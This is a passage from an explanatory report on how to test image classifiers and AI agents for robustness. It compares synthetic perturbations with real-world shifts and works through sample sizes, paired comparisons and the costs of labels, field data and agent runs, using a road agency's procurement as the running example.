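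The result also depends on what the evaluator counts. A new camera leaves the shares of wet and dry roads unchanged, so by this measure it causes no shift. The evaluator could compare the images themselves, but would first have to reduce each one to a set of features, and the distance would depend on the features chosen. If no design photograph shows snow and 1% of the new ones do, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. The direction of the comparison also matters, since the divergence of the November set from the design data is 0.511, while the divergence of the design data from the November set is 0.368.

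For a tender, the worst problem is that A and B were trained on different photographs. The same November set might be at a distance of 0.5 from A's training data and 0.1 from B's, and each distance would depend on the supplier's description of its data. A test set blurred at severity 3, by contrast, contains the same files for both bidders. The agency could instead measure every distance from its own summer photographs, which would put both bidders on the same scale, but the distances would no longer measure how unfamiliar the data are to either classifier.

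Instead of calculating distances, road engineers might rank the test sets from most to least like ordinary summer photographs. But a ranking, like the levels of rewording, doesn't show how far apart the test sets are, and engineers may disagree about whether a new county is a bigger change than a new camera. This matters if the accuracy requirement is more lenient for larger shifts, as Brown and colleagues allow, because whoever sets the distance then also sets the pass mark. The agency can avoid most of these problems by naming each condition in advance, giving it its own threshold and plotting the results as separate bars.

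Some shifts can be measured in physical units. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), software for testing systems that build maps from camera images, sets fog by visibility in metres and rain in millimetres per hour. The agency could measure both on the day its vans go out, so it could plot artificial and field results on the same axis.

### Comparing artificial tests with real shifts

The best-known evidence against using artificial tests to predict field performance comes from Taori and colleagues, who ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Most of the conditions were artificial, but they also used seven natural shifts made of unaltered images. Four of the seven were new collections of pictures, two tested whether a model stayed correct across neighbouring video frames, and the last was ImageNet-A. One of the new collections was ImageNetV2, made by repeating the procedure behind the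 original test set. Every standard model was less accurate on ImageNetV2, but the models' accuracy on the original test set predicted their ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly.

A robustness test is useful in this setting only if it adds something to the ordinary score. Taori and colleagues therefore defined *effective robustness* as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted test, and β the shifted accuracy that standard models with the same ordinary accuracy typically reach. A positive ρ means that the model does better on the shifted data than its ordinary score predicts. They then asked whether models with high effective robustness on artificial tests also had it on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for average accuracy over many image corruptions and −0.05 for worst-case attacks.

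Scores under brightness changes and Gaussian blur tracked scores on the newly collected test sets better than scores under most other perturbations did, although no single perturbation was a consistent predictor. Training a model on brightness changes or blur didn't make it substantially more robust on those test sets. ImageNetV2 was designed to reproduce the original test set, not to collect blurred pictures, so a blur test could fail to predict scores on ImageNetV2 and still predict scores on blurred photographs.

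Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared the effects of artificial and real corruptions on segmentation models, which assign every pixel of an image to a class such as road or pedestrian. The models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather. The researchers applied 15 artificial perturbations to Cityscapes images at severity 3 out of 5, and also tested the models on ACDC, a set of real street images taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night. They scored the models by the average overlap between the predicted and true regions.

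The table gives the correlations between the two sets of scores. The last column converts each correlation, r, into the chance that the artificial test puts two randomly chosen models in the right order. The formula, ½ + arcsin(r)/π, assumes that the scores follow a joint normal distribution.

| Artificial test | Real condition | Correlation | Chance of ranking two models correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
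| Mean of 15 perturbations | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

Artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well, even though it doesn't look much like real snow. Artificial fog predicted performance in real fog only slightly better than chance. Artificial frost, a semi-transparent picture of frost laid over the image, was a better guide to real fog than artificial fog was. A perturbation's name is therefore weak evidence of what it measures. The low figure for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness perturbation makes pictures lighter.

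Agnihotri and colleagues write that researchers need not go "into the wild" to collect shifted images, which is hard to reconcile with their own results for fog and night. Elsewhere they limit the claim to relative comparisons between models. They also tested only one severity and leave others for future work. Their correlations therefore support the artificial test only at that severity, and do not show that performance falls at a realistic rate as severity increases.

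### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups asked different questions. Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores on artificial and real weather. These can correlate strongly just because generally better models tend to score higher on both. Taori and colleagues removed the part of the scores that ordinary accuracy explains and examined the rest.

Raw scores are closer to what a road agency wants to know, because it needs the classifier that is most accurate on its own photographs, even if another loses less accuracy relative to the ordinary test. But the agency will have the ordinary test scores anyway, and a correlation of 0.759 between raw scores doesn't establish that an artificial test predicts field accuracy better than those scores do.

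The models also differed. The correlations of 0.24 and −0.05 come from models with special robustness training or extra training data. Some of the robustness training used perturbations similar to those in the tests, which can raise artificial scores without improving performance on real data. A supplier that tuned its product to known perturbations could weaken the link between artificial scores and field performance in the same way. Agnihotri and colleagues list 26 combinations of segmentation method and image-processing network for Cityscapes, from a 2015 design to several from 2023. Two finalists in a tender are usually closer in quality than models across that range, so the chances of ranking them correctly are lower than the table suggests.

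The task may also matter. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a related benchmark of 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors, warns that findings from image classification may not carry over to segmentation because the models' designs and training objectives differ. The road agency's purchase partly resembles what each of the two studies tested. It is a classifier, like the ImageNet models, but it has to work on street scenes in varying weather.

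### Ranking bidders and predicting accuracy

Even if artificial and field scores were perfectly correlated, the agency couldn't read a bidder's field accuracy directly from its artificial score. At severity 3 in the running example, A scores 79% and B 87%. Suppose each classifier scores 10 points lower on real motion blur of similar strength. B still leads by 8 points, so the artificial test ranked the bidders correctly. But B scores 77% on real blur, below the 85% threshold that it appeared to meet.

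Stammel and colleagues tested how well artificial changes to X-rays predict the change in a classifier's performance on images from a different scanner. They compared simple perturbations, such as blur and contrast, with images from a generator they trained to show what a patient's X-ray would have looked like on another scanner. Across 18 combinations of classifier and scanner, the changes in performance on the generated images had a correlation of 0.93 with the real changes. The best simple perturbation, a change in sharpness, had a correlation of 0.30. Each simple perturbation had one fixed strength, so a better choice of strength might have narrowed the gap.

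The figure of 0.93 is weaker evidence about ranking. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was only 0.49, which means about 114 of the 153 possible pairs were in the right order. Of these pairs, 81 compare a result on one make of scanner with a result on the other. If every classifier lost performance on the first make and gained on the second, and the generated images reproduced this, all 81 would automatically be in the right order. That would leave only 33 of the other 72 pairs in the right order, no better than chance. Those 72 pairs are the relevant ones for a buyer, who compares bidders under the same condition. Agreement was better when scanner and patient sex changed together, with a τ of 0.83, though that figure also pools several conditions.

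The generated images also gave unreliable estimates of the size of the change. In mammography, they got its direction right in 96% of cases but underestimated the loss on one older scanner. Their average error there was 0.031 on a performance scale with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.033 to 0.040 for the simple perturbations. Training the generator still required collecting images from the target scanner, although these did not need diagnostic labels.

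Even realistic-looking perturbations need to be checked against field performance. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, calibrates artificial rain and snow against real images. Each severity level must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real weather on selected measures of appearance. This calibration doesn't test whether robustness rankings carry over to natural weather, a limitation noted in the benchmark's documentation.

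The gap can be even wider when a system acts on its own output. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 72 perturbations of camera images and laser-scanner data, first to recordings and then to the live sensors of a Volkswagen Passat on a public street. Some camera perturbations that seemed mild on recordings made the car leave its lane or collide. For the laser scanner, how much a perturbation reduced object detection on recordings was only weakly related to failures on the road. A steering error changes what the camera sees next, so small errors can build up. *Failure or Drift?* (2026) raises a similar concern about mapping systems, where one wrong position estimate affects later ones. The road-damage classifier judges each photograph separately, so a test on stored photographs should mislead the agency less than it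 would a buyer of self-driving cars.

### The Natural Robustness Toolkit

The software company Kitware develops NRTK with funding from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The release notes for NRTK v1.0.0 list 27 kinds of perturbation. Twelve change blur, brightness, colour or noise. Eight are optical, and most of these simulate how a camera's aperture and detector, vibration and air turbulence affect an image. The rest cover geometric changes, haze, water droplets and an experimental image generator.

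An evaluator who uses an ordinary blur filter picks a filter size, which may not match any blur that occurs in the field. A physics-based perturbation instead computes the degraded image from properties of the camera and its surroundings. The agency could use one to estimate how a cheaper lens or a van with a rougher ride would affect its photographs before buying either. Most of NRTK's examples use aerial images, so the agency would have to check the settings carefully.

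Physical formulas make realistic results more likely but don't guarantee them. NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) says the developers have verified that the code performs the intended calculations, gives repeatable results and rejects invalid settings. Work on operational realism, real-world benchmarks and independent validation was still in progress in February 2026. The document also warns that applying blur and noise one after the other may not reproduce the effect of both arising together in a camera.

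The comparison with real degraded images has already been delayed. NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2025), the November version of the same page, scheduled it for December 2025, and the February version moved it to March 2026. The developers promise quarterly updates, but the copy of the page that accompanied a later release in June 2026 still showed the February status.

Conference announcements since February add little. Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026) describes a March talk on detecting ships. The company gave the talk in a restricted session, and the data are not public. Kitware's *GEOINT Symposium 2026* (2026) announces a May talk on simulated sensor changes in overhead images. Neither reports how well simulated results matched field results. NRTK's status page lists the March talk under independent validation, but a Kitware employee presented it. A planned paper on BDD100k, a public set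 of driving images, would be more relevant to a road agency.

NRTK's developers call its perturbations "indicative rather than authoritative". They recommend them for early screening and for comparing models, but consider them unsuitable as the only source of validation, for regulatory certification or for precise predictions of real-world performance. By the same reasoning, an agency could use NRTK scores to help compare bidders' models, but would struggle to justify rejecting a bidder solely for missing an accuracy threshold on simulated images.

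### Using artificial tests to choose the field tests

In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, Kitware engineers RichardWebster and Veenhuis (2026) call field data the "gold standard" for evaluating robustness but note that collecting it for every condition that matters is expensive. They recommend artificial tests for finding where a model is most fragile. A buyer can use the same approach by testing both classifiers under many artificial conditions, then collecting field photographs for the few that could change its decision.

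For the road agency, blur is one of those conditions. The artificial curves cross at severity 1.5, and the share of photographs at severity 2 or above is 30% in the blurrier mix and 10% in the sharper one. The agency therefore needs to find out how often its vans' photographs are that blurred, and whether B still leads when the blur is real.

The agency could answer the second question by driving the same roads slowly and then at normal speed on the same day. Engineers could label the sharp photographs and transfer the labels to blurred ones of the same spot, which would save work and keep the comparison fair. If B also leads on the real photographs, the agency has better grounds for trusting the artificial-blur results at severities it didn't photograph. If A leads, the field result should count for more. Brown and colleagues describe a similar test for audio, in which a person repeats a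 phrase against different levels of background noise instead of an evaluator adding noise to a recording.

A small performance loss on an artificial test is not a good reason to skip a field test. In the mammography experiments, Stammel and colleagues found that simple perturbations caused almost no loss, while real scanners caused substantial losses. The agency should therefore collect wet-road photographs if its roads are wet for much of the year, even if both classifiers pass an artificial rain test. Heavy snow may be too rare to photograph before the contract is awarded. In that case, an artificial snow test is the best evidence available, and the agency's engineers can check a sample of the classifier's results after the first real snowfall.

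## What a robustness test costs

Field data cost much more than artificial data, so it makes sense to test under many artificial conditions and only a few real ones. At an assumed $2 a label, the road agency could label one set of photographs for $2,450 and reuse it for 31 artificial test conditions, while labeling new photographs for each of 31 field conditions would cost $75,950. For an AI agent, the main expense is usually running the agent, which can cost more than $100,000.

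### The terms of the bill

The cost of a test is

Cost = C + L + G + (S × n × m × K × p) + E + D.

C is the cost of collecting data, L the cost of labelling them and G the cost of generating perturbed copies. The bracket is the cost of running the systems, where S is the number of systems, n the number of test items, m the number of test conditions, K the number of repeats and p the price of one run. E is the cost of expert analysis and D the cost of delaying the purchase. If a supplier later submits a new version, the agency has another system to test.

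| Expense | For a second bidder | For a new version |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data (C) | Nothing extra | Nothing extra, unless the roads or cameras have changed |
| Labelling (L) | Nothing extra | Nothing extra, unless the data are new |
| Generating perturbations (G) | Nothing extra | Nothing extra |
| Running the system | Full cost again | Full cost again |
| Expert analysis (E) | Part of the cost again | Part of the cost again |
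| Delay (D) | Little, if the tests run side by side | Possibly another wait |

The agency can reuse its photographs only while they remain hidden. If a supplier gets hold of them, the agency has to collect and label a new set.

### How many photographs

A classifier's accuracy on a sample of photographs differs by chance from its accuracy on all the photographs the vans might take. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true accuracy is q, a single answer has variance q(1 − q), and the average of n independent answers has variance q(1 − q)/n. The square root of that is the standard error. About 95% of samples give an average within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so the margin of error is

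e = 1.96 √(q(1 − q)/n), which rearranges to n = 1.96² q(1 − q)/e².

For an accuracy near 85% and a margin of 2 percentage points, n = 3.8416 × 0.1275/0.0004 = 1,224.5, so the agency needs 1,225 photographs. Halving the margin to 1 point would take four times as many. The margin also depends on the accuracy. With 1,225 photographs, bidder A's margin is 1.2 points on unblurred images, where A scores 95%, and 2.8 points at severity 5, where A scores 50%.

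These margins apply to one test condition at a time. With 31 conditions, between one and two of the 95% intervals will miss the true value on average. The agency should therefore be wary of rejecting a bidder for narrowly missing a threshold in only one condition.

Overall accuracy is also easier to measure than the share of damage that a classifier finds. Suppose 10% of the photographs show damage and the classifier recognises 80% of those. A random sample of 1,225 photographs would include only about 122 that show damage, which gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points on the 80% figure. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take 1,537 photographs of damage, or about 15,370 photographs in all. The agency can label fewer photographs by including more damaged roads in the sample, but it then has to reweight the results to estimate overall accuracy. Finding the damage can take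 a lot of searching. *Road Damage Detection Using Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports collecting 163,664 road images with seven Japanese local governments, then annotating and releasing 9,053 of them, about one in 18.

### Why perturbed copies are not independent evidence

The formula assumes independent items, but 31 versions of one photograph all show the same road, and a classifier that misses a faint crack in the original will probably miss it in most of the copies. If the agency tests 1,225 photographs in 31 conditions, it gets 37,975 answers but has evidence from only 1,225 places.

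The loss depends on how strongly the answers correlate. For m versions of each photograph whose answers have an average correlation r, the average over all the answers is as precise as one from

n × m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent photographs. With no correlation, all 37,975 answers count. With perfect correlation, the denominator is 31 and only 1,225 count. An assumed correlation of 0.5 gives 37,975/16, or about 2,370.

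Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on tests of language models. One test, MGSM, has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but allowing for the ten versions of each question raised it to 1.62. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, keeping all the rewordings of each question together. The same method works for photographs and their copies.

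Photographs of neighbouring stretches of road also tend to resemble each other. If the agency took ten consecutive frames from each of 123 streets, it would have 1,230 photographs but much less evidence than the formula assumes. It should spread the photographs across the road network.

The overlap still helps in measuring the drop from one severity to the next, because every severity uses the same roads.

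### Testing both bidders on the same photographs

A comparison between bidders benefits in the same way. Miller gives the standard error of the difference between two scores as

SE(A − B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B) ),

where r is now the correlation between the two bidders' results on the same items. It is normally positive, because photographs that are hard for one classifier tend to be hard for the other. If each bidder had its own photographs, r would be zero.

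At blur severity 2, A scores 88% and B 90%. If each bidder is tested on 1,225 separate photographs, the margin of error on B's 2-point lead is 2.5 points, so the lead could easily be chance. If both classify the same 1,225 photographs, and only B is right on 5% of them and only A on 3%, the margin falls to 1.6 points and B's lead is between 0.4 and 3.6 points. The 5% and 3% are also assumptions, and imply a correlation of about 0.6. To get the same margin with separate photographs, the agency would need about 3,000 for each bidder. A buyer who compares figures from the bidders' own tests loses this precision, even if both bidders tested honestly.

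Before the test, the agency can also ask how likely it is to detect a real difference. Miller's sample-size formula for a paired comparison, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² v/δ².

Here v is the variance of the difference on a single item. In the example, the difference is 1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right and 0 otherwise, so v = 0.08 − 0.02² = 0.0796. Detecting a true lead of 2 points takes about 1,560 photographs. A set of 1,225 is enough to estimate each bidder's accuracy to within 2 points but slightly too small to distinguish between them reliably at severity 2. At severity 5, where B leads by 24 points, the same set is far larger than necessary.

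### Labels and runs for the road agency

Suppose the agency tests six perturbations: blur, noise, darkness, haze, water droplets and altered colour. Each has five severities, and the unaltered photographs are one more condition, so there are 6 × 5 + 1 = 31 conditions. The table compares an artificial test with a field test that uses different photographs in every condition. The $2 price per label is an assumption.

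| | Artificial test | Field test |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs to label | 1,225 | 37,975 |
| Cost of labels | $2,450 | $75,950 |
| Runs per bidder | 37,975 | 37,975 |

Even at an assumed cent per photograph, running a classifier 37,975 times costs about $380 per bidder, so the agency could test a third or fourth bidder for little more than the cost of the analyst's time.

Label prices vary with the skill required. AWS's *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice* lists crowd-work payments that start at 1.2 cents for classifying an image and range from 3.6 cents to $1.20 for drawing boxes around objects. Each payment covers one worker, and a buyer may want several workers to label each image. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowd workers labelled each text for a total of about £0.41, including platform fees.

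Experts cost much more. *FLARE* (2026), a framework for adopting AI in healthcare, estimates that a radiologist takes 22 minutes to label one case, which costs 16.28 Canadian dollars (CAD). At that price, 1,225 labels would cost about CAD 19,900 and 37,975 about CAD 618,000. Gathering and preparing each case adds only CAD 3.75. *FLARE* values the radiologist's time at less than CAD 45 an hour, so the difference would be larger for a buyer who paid more.

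Large labelling jobs can be expensive even at low wages. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) used 5,000 hours of paid annotation in India at €4.50 an hour, or €22,500 in total. At an assumed €30 an hour, the same work would cost €150,000. The researchers also had to write labelling rules for the two of the four image collections that had none.

### Collecting photographs on real roads

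Road surveys give some idea of collection costs. In July 2026 the engineering firm Applied Research Associates offered to survey and rate about 119 miles of road in Burnet County, Texas, for $35,680, or roughly $300 a mile (*HGAC Cost Estimate for Pavement Analysis Services for Burnet County, TX*, 2026). The firm's vans typically take roadside images every 20 feet, so the survey would cover about 31,400 locations at $1.14 each, including the damage ratings.

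Agencies with larger networks have paid less per mile. Luo, Gong and colleagues surveyed US highway agencies and interviewed pavement experts in 2021 for *Improving Data Quality of Automated Pavement Condition Data Collection*. Virginia paid $100 to $200 a mile, including independent checks. One small Iowa city chose a bid of $105 a mile, and Minnesota, which runs its own vans, spent about $55 a mile, including the cost of replacing them.

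If the agency wants 1,225 photographs taken 100 metres apart, so that neighbouring photographs are less alike, its van has to cover about 76 miles. At $100 a mile, the driving costs about $7,600 for one condition and about $236,000 for 31, three times as much as the labels. This estimate is probably far too high for an agency whose vans already photograph its roads, because survey prices also cover laser measurements that the test doesn't need. But the agency would still have to schedule drives for unusual conditions.

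An ordinary survey contract may not supply the conditions the test needs. Applied Research Associates collects data only on dry roads, between an hour after sunrise and an hour before sunset, because those conditions give the most consistent measurements. Such a survey would provide good photographs for severity 0 but none of a wet road at dusk. The agency would have to negotiate different terms or send its own vans.

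### The cost of running an agent

With an agent, the price of each run matters most. Suppose a public body tests one on 100 tasks in the same 31 conditions, with eight repeats. That makes 24,800 runs, about a third fewer than for the road classifier. But at an assumed $5 a run, they cost $124,000, and testing a second bidder's agent brings the total to $248,000.

The best-known measured costs come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering tasks such as programming, web browsing and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the website of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, estimates that running the same programme eight times would cost roughly $320,000. That figure is the original cost multiplied by eight,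 and nobody has reported paying it.

Newer prices vary widely. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) recalculated the cost of running 34 agent configurations on 48 software repair tasks as $5,399.89, or $3.31 per attempt. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra cost $7.09 per coding task at its highest effort setting. *CFAgentBench* (2026) tests agents five times on each of 40 construction-finance tasks. Those 200 runs cost as little as $0.78 with an openly available model and would cost about $57 at list prices for Claude Opus 4.8. The table applies these prices to the 24,800 runs.

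| Price basis | Price per run | Cost of 24,800 runs |
|---|---|---|
| *CFAgentBench*, cheapest open model | $0.004 | $97 |
| *CFAgentBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.29 | $7,100 |
| Kapoor and colleagues, average | $1.84 | $45,700 |
| Srinivasan and Menzies, average | $3.31 | $82,100 |
| Assumption in the example | $5.00 | $124,000 |
| Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra on coding | $7.09 | $175,800 |

The assumed $5 is therefore realistic for a leading model on long technical tasks, but too high for short office tasks. A single ordinary test is often affordable. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. Running those benchmarks eight times under each of 31 conditions would raise the cost to $198,400. Even that may be too low, because perturbations can lengthen runs, as they did in the office benchmark.

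Prices also differ greatly between benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues found that one run through a benchmark of scientific data analysis cost $13 on average, while one through a web-browsing benchmark averaged over $450. They skipped one model on the web benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Hugging Face lists prices from $7.80 to $2,829 for different agents on GAIA, a test of general research questions, and about $9,500 for a benchmark in which an agent replicates research papers. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through a benchmark of software problems that include images cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models.

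Agents that cost more to test don't necessarily score higher. On *EarthVerse* (2026), a natural-hazards benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 73.5 for $44, while GPT-4o scored 39.2 for $516. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 85.0, and cost $3,272 to test. The *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, can matter as much as the model. On the web benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues spent $171 on one combination of model and scaffold and $1,577 on another that scored two points lower.

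### What the repeats buy

Spending $124,000 on an agent test doesn't guarantee a precise comparison, because repeats are no substitute for more tasks. Suppose, as Miller does in one illustration, that task difficulty varies evenly from impossible to certain and that two systems' success rates have a correlation of 0.5. The smallest true difference that a paired comparison has an 80% chance of detecting is then

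δ = 2.8 √( (1/12 + 1/(3K))/n ).

The term 1/12 comes from differences between tasks, so repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce it. Random variation between runs of the same task adds the term 1/(3K), which shrinks as the number of repeats K increases. With 100 tasks run once each, δ is about 18 points. Eight repeats reduce it to 10 points, but unlimited repeats would reduce it only to 8. Running 800 different tasks once each takes as many runs as repeating 100 tasks eight times, and it reduces δ to 6 points. However, someone would have to write and check 700 more tasks, and single runs would not show which tasks an agent completes every time.

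Srinivasan and Menzies found a real case of this problem. On their 48 tasks, the top-scoring configuration cost $170.78 and led one that cost $34.16 by 14.6 points. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they could not rule out chance. Their test uses only the tasks on which the two agents disagree. Even if every disagreement favours the same agent, a significant result requires at least six, because six coin tosses all land the same way about 3% of the time and five do so about 6% of the time. Six tasks out of 48 is a gap of 12.5 points, and disagreements in the other direction raise the requirement. The 48 tasks are therefore too few to justify paying five times as much, although the result doesn't show that the two configurations are equally good.

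Adding tasks doesn't remove every kind of uncertainty either. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 benchmarks in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of rankings was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete agents but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the models inside them, because a model may do well with one scaffold and badly with another. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.1. A buyer therefore can't avoid the cost of a test by looking up the bidder's underlying model on a public leaderboard, and has to run the product that the bidder is selling. The high figures for complete agents come from groups of agents that vary widely in quality, so they are compatible with Srinivasan and Menzies' doubts about close pairs.

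### Estimating the price per run

The price per run depends partly on how long the buyer lets an agent work. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports results on cybersecurity tasks under different token limits. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model could reliably complete tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million, that rose to about four hours. A low limit saves money but can make a capable agent look weak. It may also exaggerate the effect of perturbations, since an agent that needs extra steps to recover from a fault will reach the limit sooner. A sensible limit is what the buyer would be willing to pay per task in normal use.

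Published costs can be badly out of date or wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the costs of 333 entries on Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard at standard prices. The typical published figure was accurate, but one was 11.7 times too high, apparently because the software counted stored text twice. Others were five times the current cost because the supplier had since cut its prices. Token counts are a better basis for a budget than published costs because the buyer can multiply them by today's prices.

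A small trial on the buyer's own tasks is better still, if it includes hard ones. In the software repair data, the hardest tasks cost $4.38 per attempt and medium-difficulty tasks cost $2.59. An estimate based only on the medium-difficulty tasks was about 20% too low.

### Staff time and delay

Invoices from model suppliers don't include the cost of staff who prepare the test and examine its results. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software for it. After paying for a set of runs, they also found that one scaffold contained examples from the test, and they had to discard those results. Checking a few runs before the full test might have saved much of that money.

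Independent evaluators seldom publish their fees for testing an AI product, so the agency would have to ask for quotes. Road surveys again offer a rough comparison. An engineer at a consultancy told Luo and colleagues that checking survey data adds only about 10% to the cost if the data need no manual correction. If they do, the engineer said, the added cost is unpredictable. In four states, engineers spent months validating a year's data, and California had three people doing this full-time. The road agency should budget for similar work if its engineers have to settle disputed labels or find out why a classifier fails on wet concrete.

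A test adds delay costs only if it takes longer than the rest of the evaluation. Artificial tests seldom do, and even agent tests can be quick. Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluations from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once. A field test, however, may have to wait for the right weather. If bids arrive in May and the agency wants photographs from November, the purchase is delayed by about 26 weeks. At an assumed $1,000 a week in lost savings, the delay costs $26,000, more than ten times the price of the artificial test's labels. The agency can avoid the wait by collecting its winter photographs the year before it invites bids.

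## Getting the same measurement from fewer tests

The road agency would save little with a cheaper artificial test, because its labels cost only $2,450. Savings matter more when each label or run is expensive, as with a radiologist's diagnosis or a $5 agent run. An evaluator can cut the number of conditions, labels or tasks, but every method depends on an assumption about the systems or the data, and some preserve only the bidders' ranking.

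### Screening the bidders first

Suppose four suppliers offer agents to the public body that planned 100 tasks, 31 conditions and eight repeats. Fully testing all four would cost $496,000. The body could instead screen the agents first by running each one on every task once with no perturbation and once with each of the six perturbations at severity 3. That takes 700 runs per agent, or $3,500. Fully testing only the best two would then bring the total to $262,000.

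The screen must not eliminate the eventual winner. Testing only on clean inputs could easily do that, since bidder A leads on unblurred photographs but bidder B leads from severity 2 upwards. Miller's assumptions also imply that a gap of less than about 7 points could be chance, if results in the seven conditions vary like repeated runs. The body should therefore eliminate only bidders that are clearly behind, even if that leaves three finalists.

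*Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) presents a staged test for HELM, a large collection of language-model benchmarks. Each new model is first tested on 20 examples. If its rank is clearly too low to matter, testing stops. Otherwise the sample grows to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally the full set. On seven models not used to design the procedure, it gave ranks close to the full results with up to 200 times less computing. The savings are largest for weak models and would be much smaller when comparing two strong finalists, because any model that might be the best goes through every stage.

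Perlitz and colleagues also found that HELM's ranking hardly changed when they used fewer examples from each dataset, but became much less reliable when they dropped whole datasets. By analogy, a buyer short of money should probably use fewer items in each test condition before it removes conditions. For a fixed number of runs, the researchers got more reliable rankings by spreading the runs over new combinations of question and prompt than by running every question with every prompt. A buyer testing an agent could do the same with tasks and severities, but it would no longer see how the agent's performance on the same task changes as severity rises.

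### Searching for the threshold by bisection

A buyer who needs only the tolerated severity can find it by bisection, testing the middle of the range and then searching the half that must contain the answer. With an 85% threshold, the evaluator starts at severity 3. A scores 79% there and fails, so the evaluator tries severity 2, where A passes with 88%. A's tolerated severity, in whole steps, is 2. B passes at severity 3 with 87% and fails at 4 with 82%, so its tolerated severity is 3.

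The search never needs more than three of the five severities, so six perturbations take at most 19 conditions instead of 31, including the unaltered one. This reduces the cost of testing the agent from $124,000 to at most $76,000, but it saves almost nothing for the road classifier, where extra severities cost little.

Bisection assumes that performance only falls as severity rises. If an average curve dips at severity 2 and recovers at 3, a search that records a pass at 3 will never find the dip. The method also makes no sense for levels without a reliable order, such as kinds of rewording or edits to an agent's tools.

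Chance errors can also send the search the wrong way. B's true accuracy at severity 3 is only 2 points above the 85% threshold. Its measured accuracy would fall below the threshold about one time in 50 with 1,225 photographs, but about one time in seven with 300. The evaluator would then record a tolerated severity of 2 and might never notice the mistake. A sensible precaution is to add photographs whenever a result falls within its margin of error of the threshold.

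The search also leaves most of the curve unmeasured. The agency would know A's accuracy at severities 0, 2 and 3 and B's at 0, 3 and 4. It could not calculate either bidder's expected accuracy over a year's photographs, which determines the better bidder in the blurrier mix.

### Sampling more where results vary more

Suppose the agency wants A's overall accuracy on the photographs its vans actually take, in the blurrier mix. It could label a random sample, but most of those photographs would be sharp, and A gets nearly all the sharp ones right. Each such label adds little information. Stratified sampling divides the photographs into groups and samples each group separately. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, sets the number of labels for group h at

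m_h = M × N_h σ_h / Σⱼ N_j σ_j,

where M is the total number of labels, N_h the size of the group and σ_h the standard deviation of the results within it. For right-or-wrong answers with accuracy q, σ is √(q(1 − q)).

Software can sort photographs by blur without labels. The table shows the formula applied to two groups, using the assumed figures for A and the blurrier mix.

| | Severity 0–1 | Severity 2–5 |
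|---|---|---|
| Share of photographs | 70% | 30% |
| A's accuracy | 94.4% | 77.5% |
| Standard deviation | 0.229 | 0.417 |
| Share × standard deviation | 0.161 | 0.125 |
| Labels, out of 1,225 | 688 | 537 |

The blurred photographs receive 44% of the labels although they make up 30% of the pool. The evaluator must therefore weight the two accuracies by each group's share of the pool: 0.7 × 94.4 + 0.3 × 77.5 = 89.4%. A plain average over the labelled photographs would give about 87%. With this allocation, 1,052 labels give as precise an estimate as 1,225 labels on randomly chosen photographs, a reduction of 14%.

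The evaluator needs the standard deviations before it has the labels to calculate them from. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates them with a surrogate, a smaller and cheaper model that answers every question ten times. Questions on which its answers differ in meaning are probably hard for the larger model too. Liu and colleagues sort the questions into five groups by how much the surrogate's answers differ, and label more questions in the groups where they differ more.

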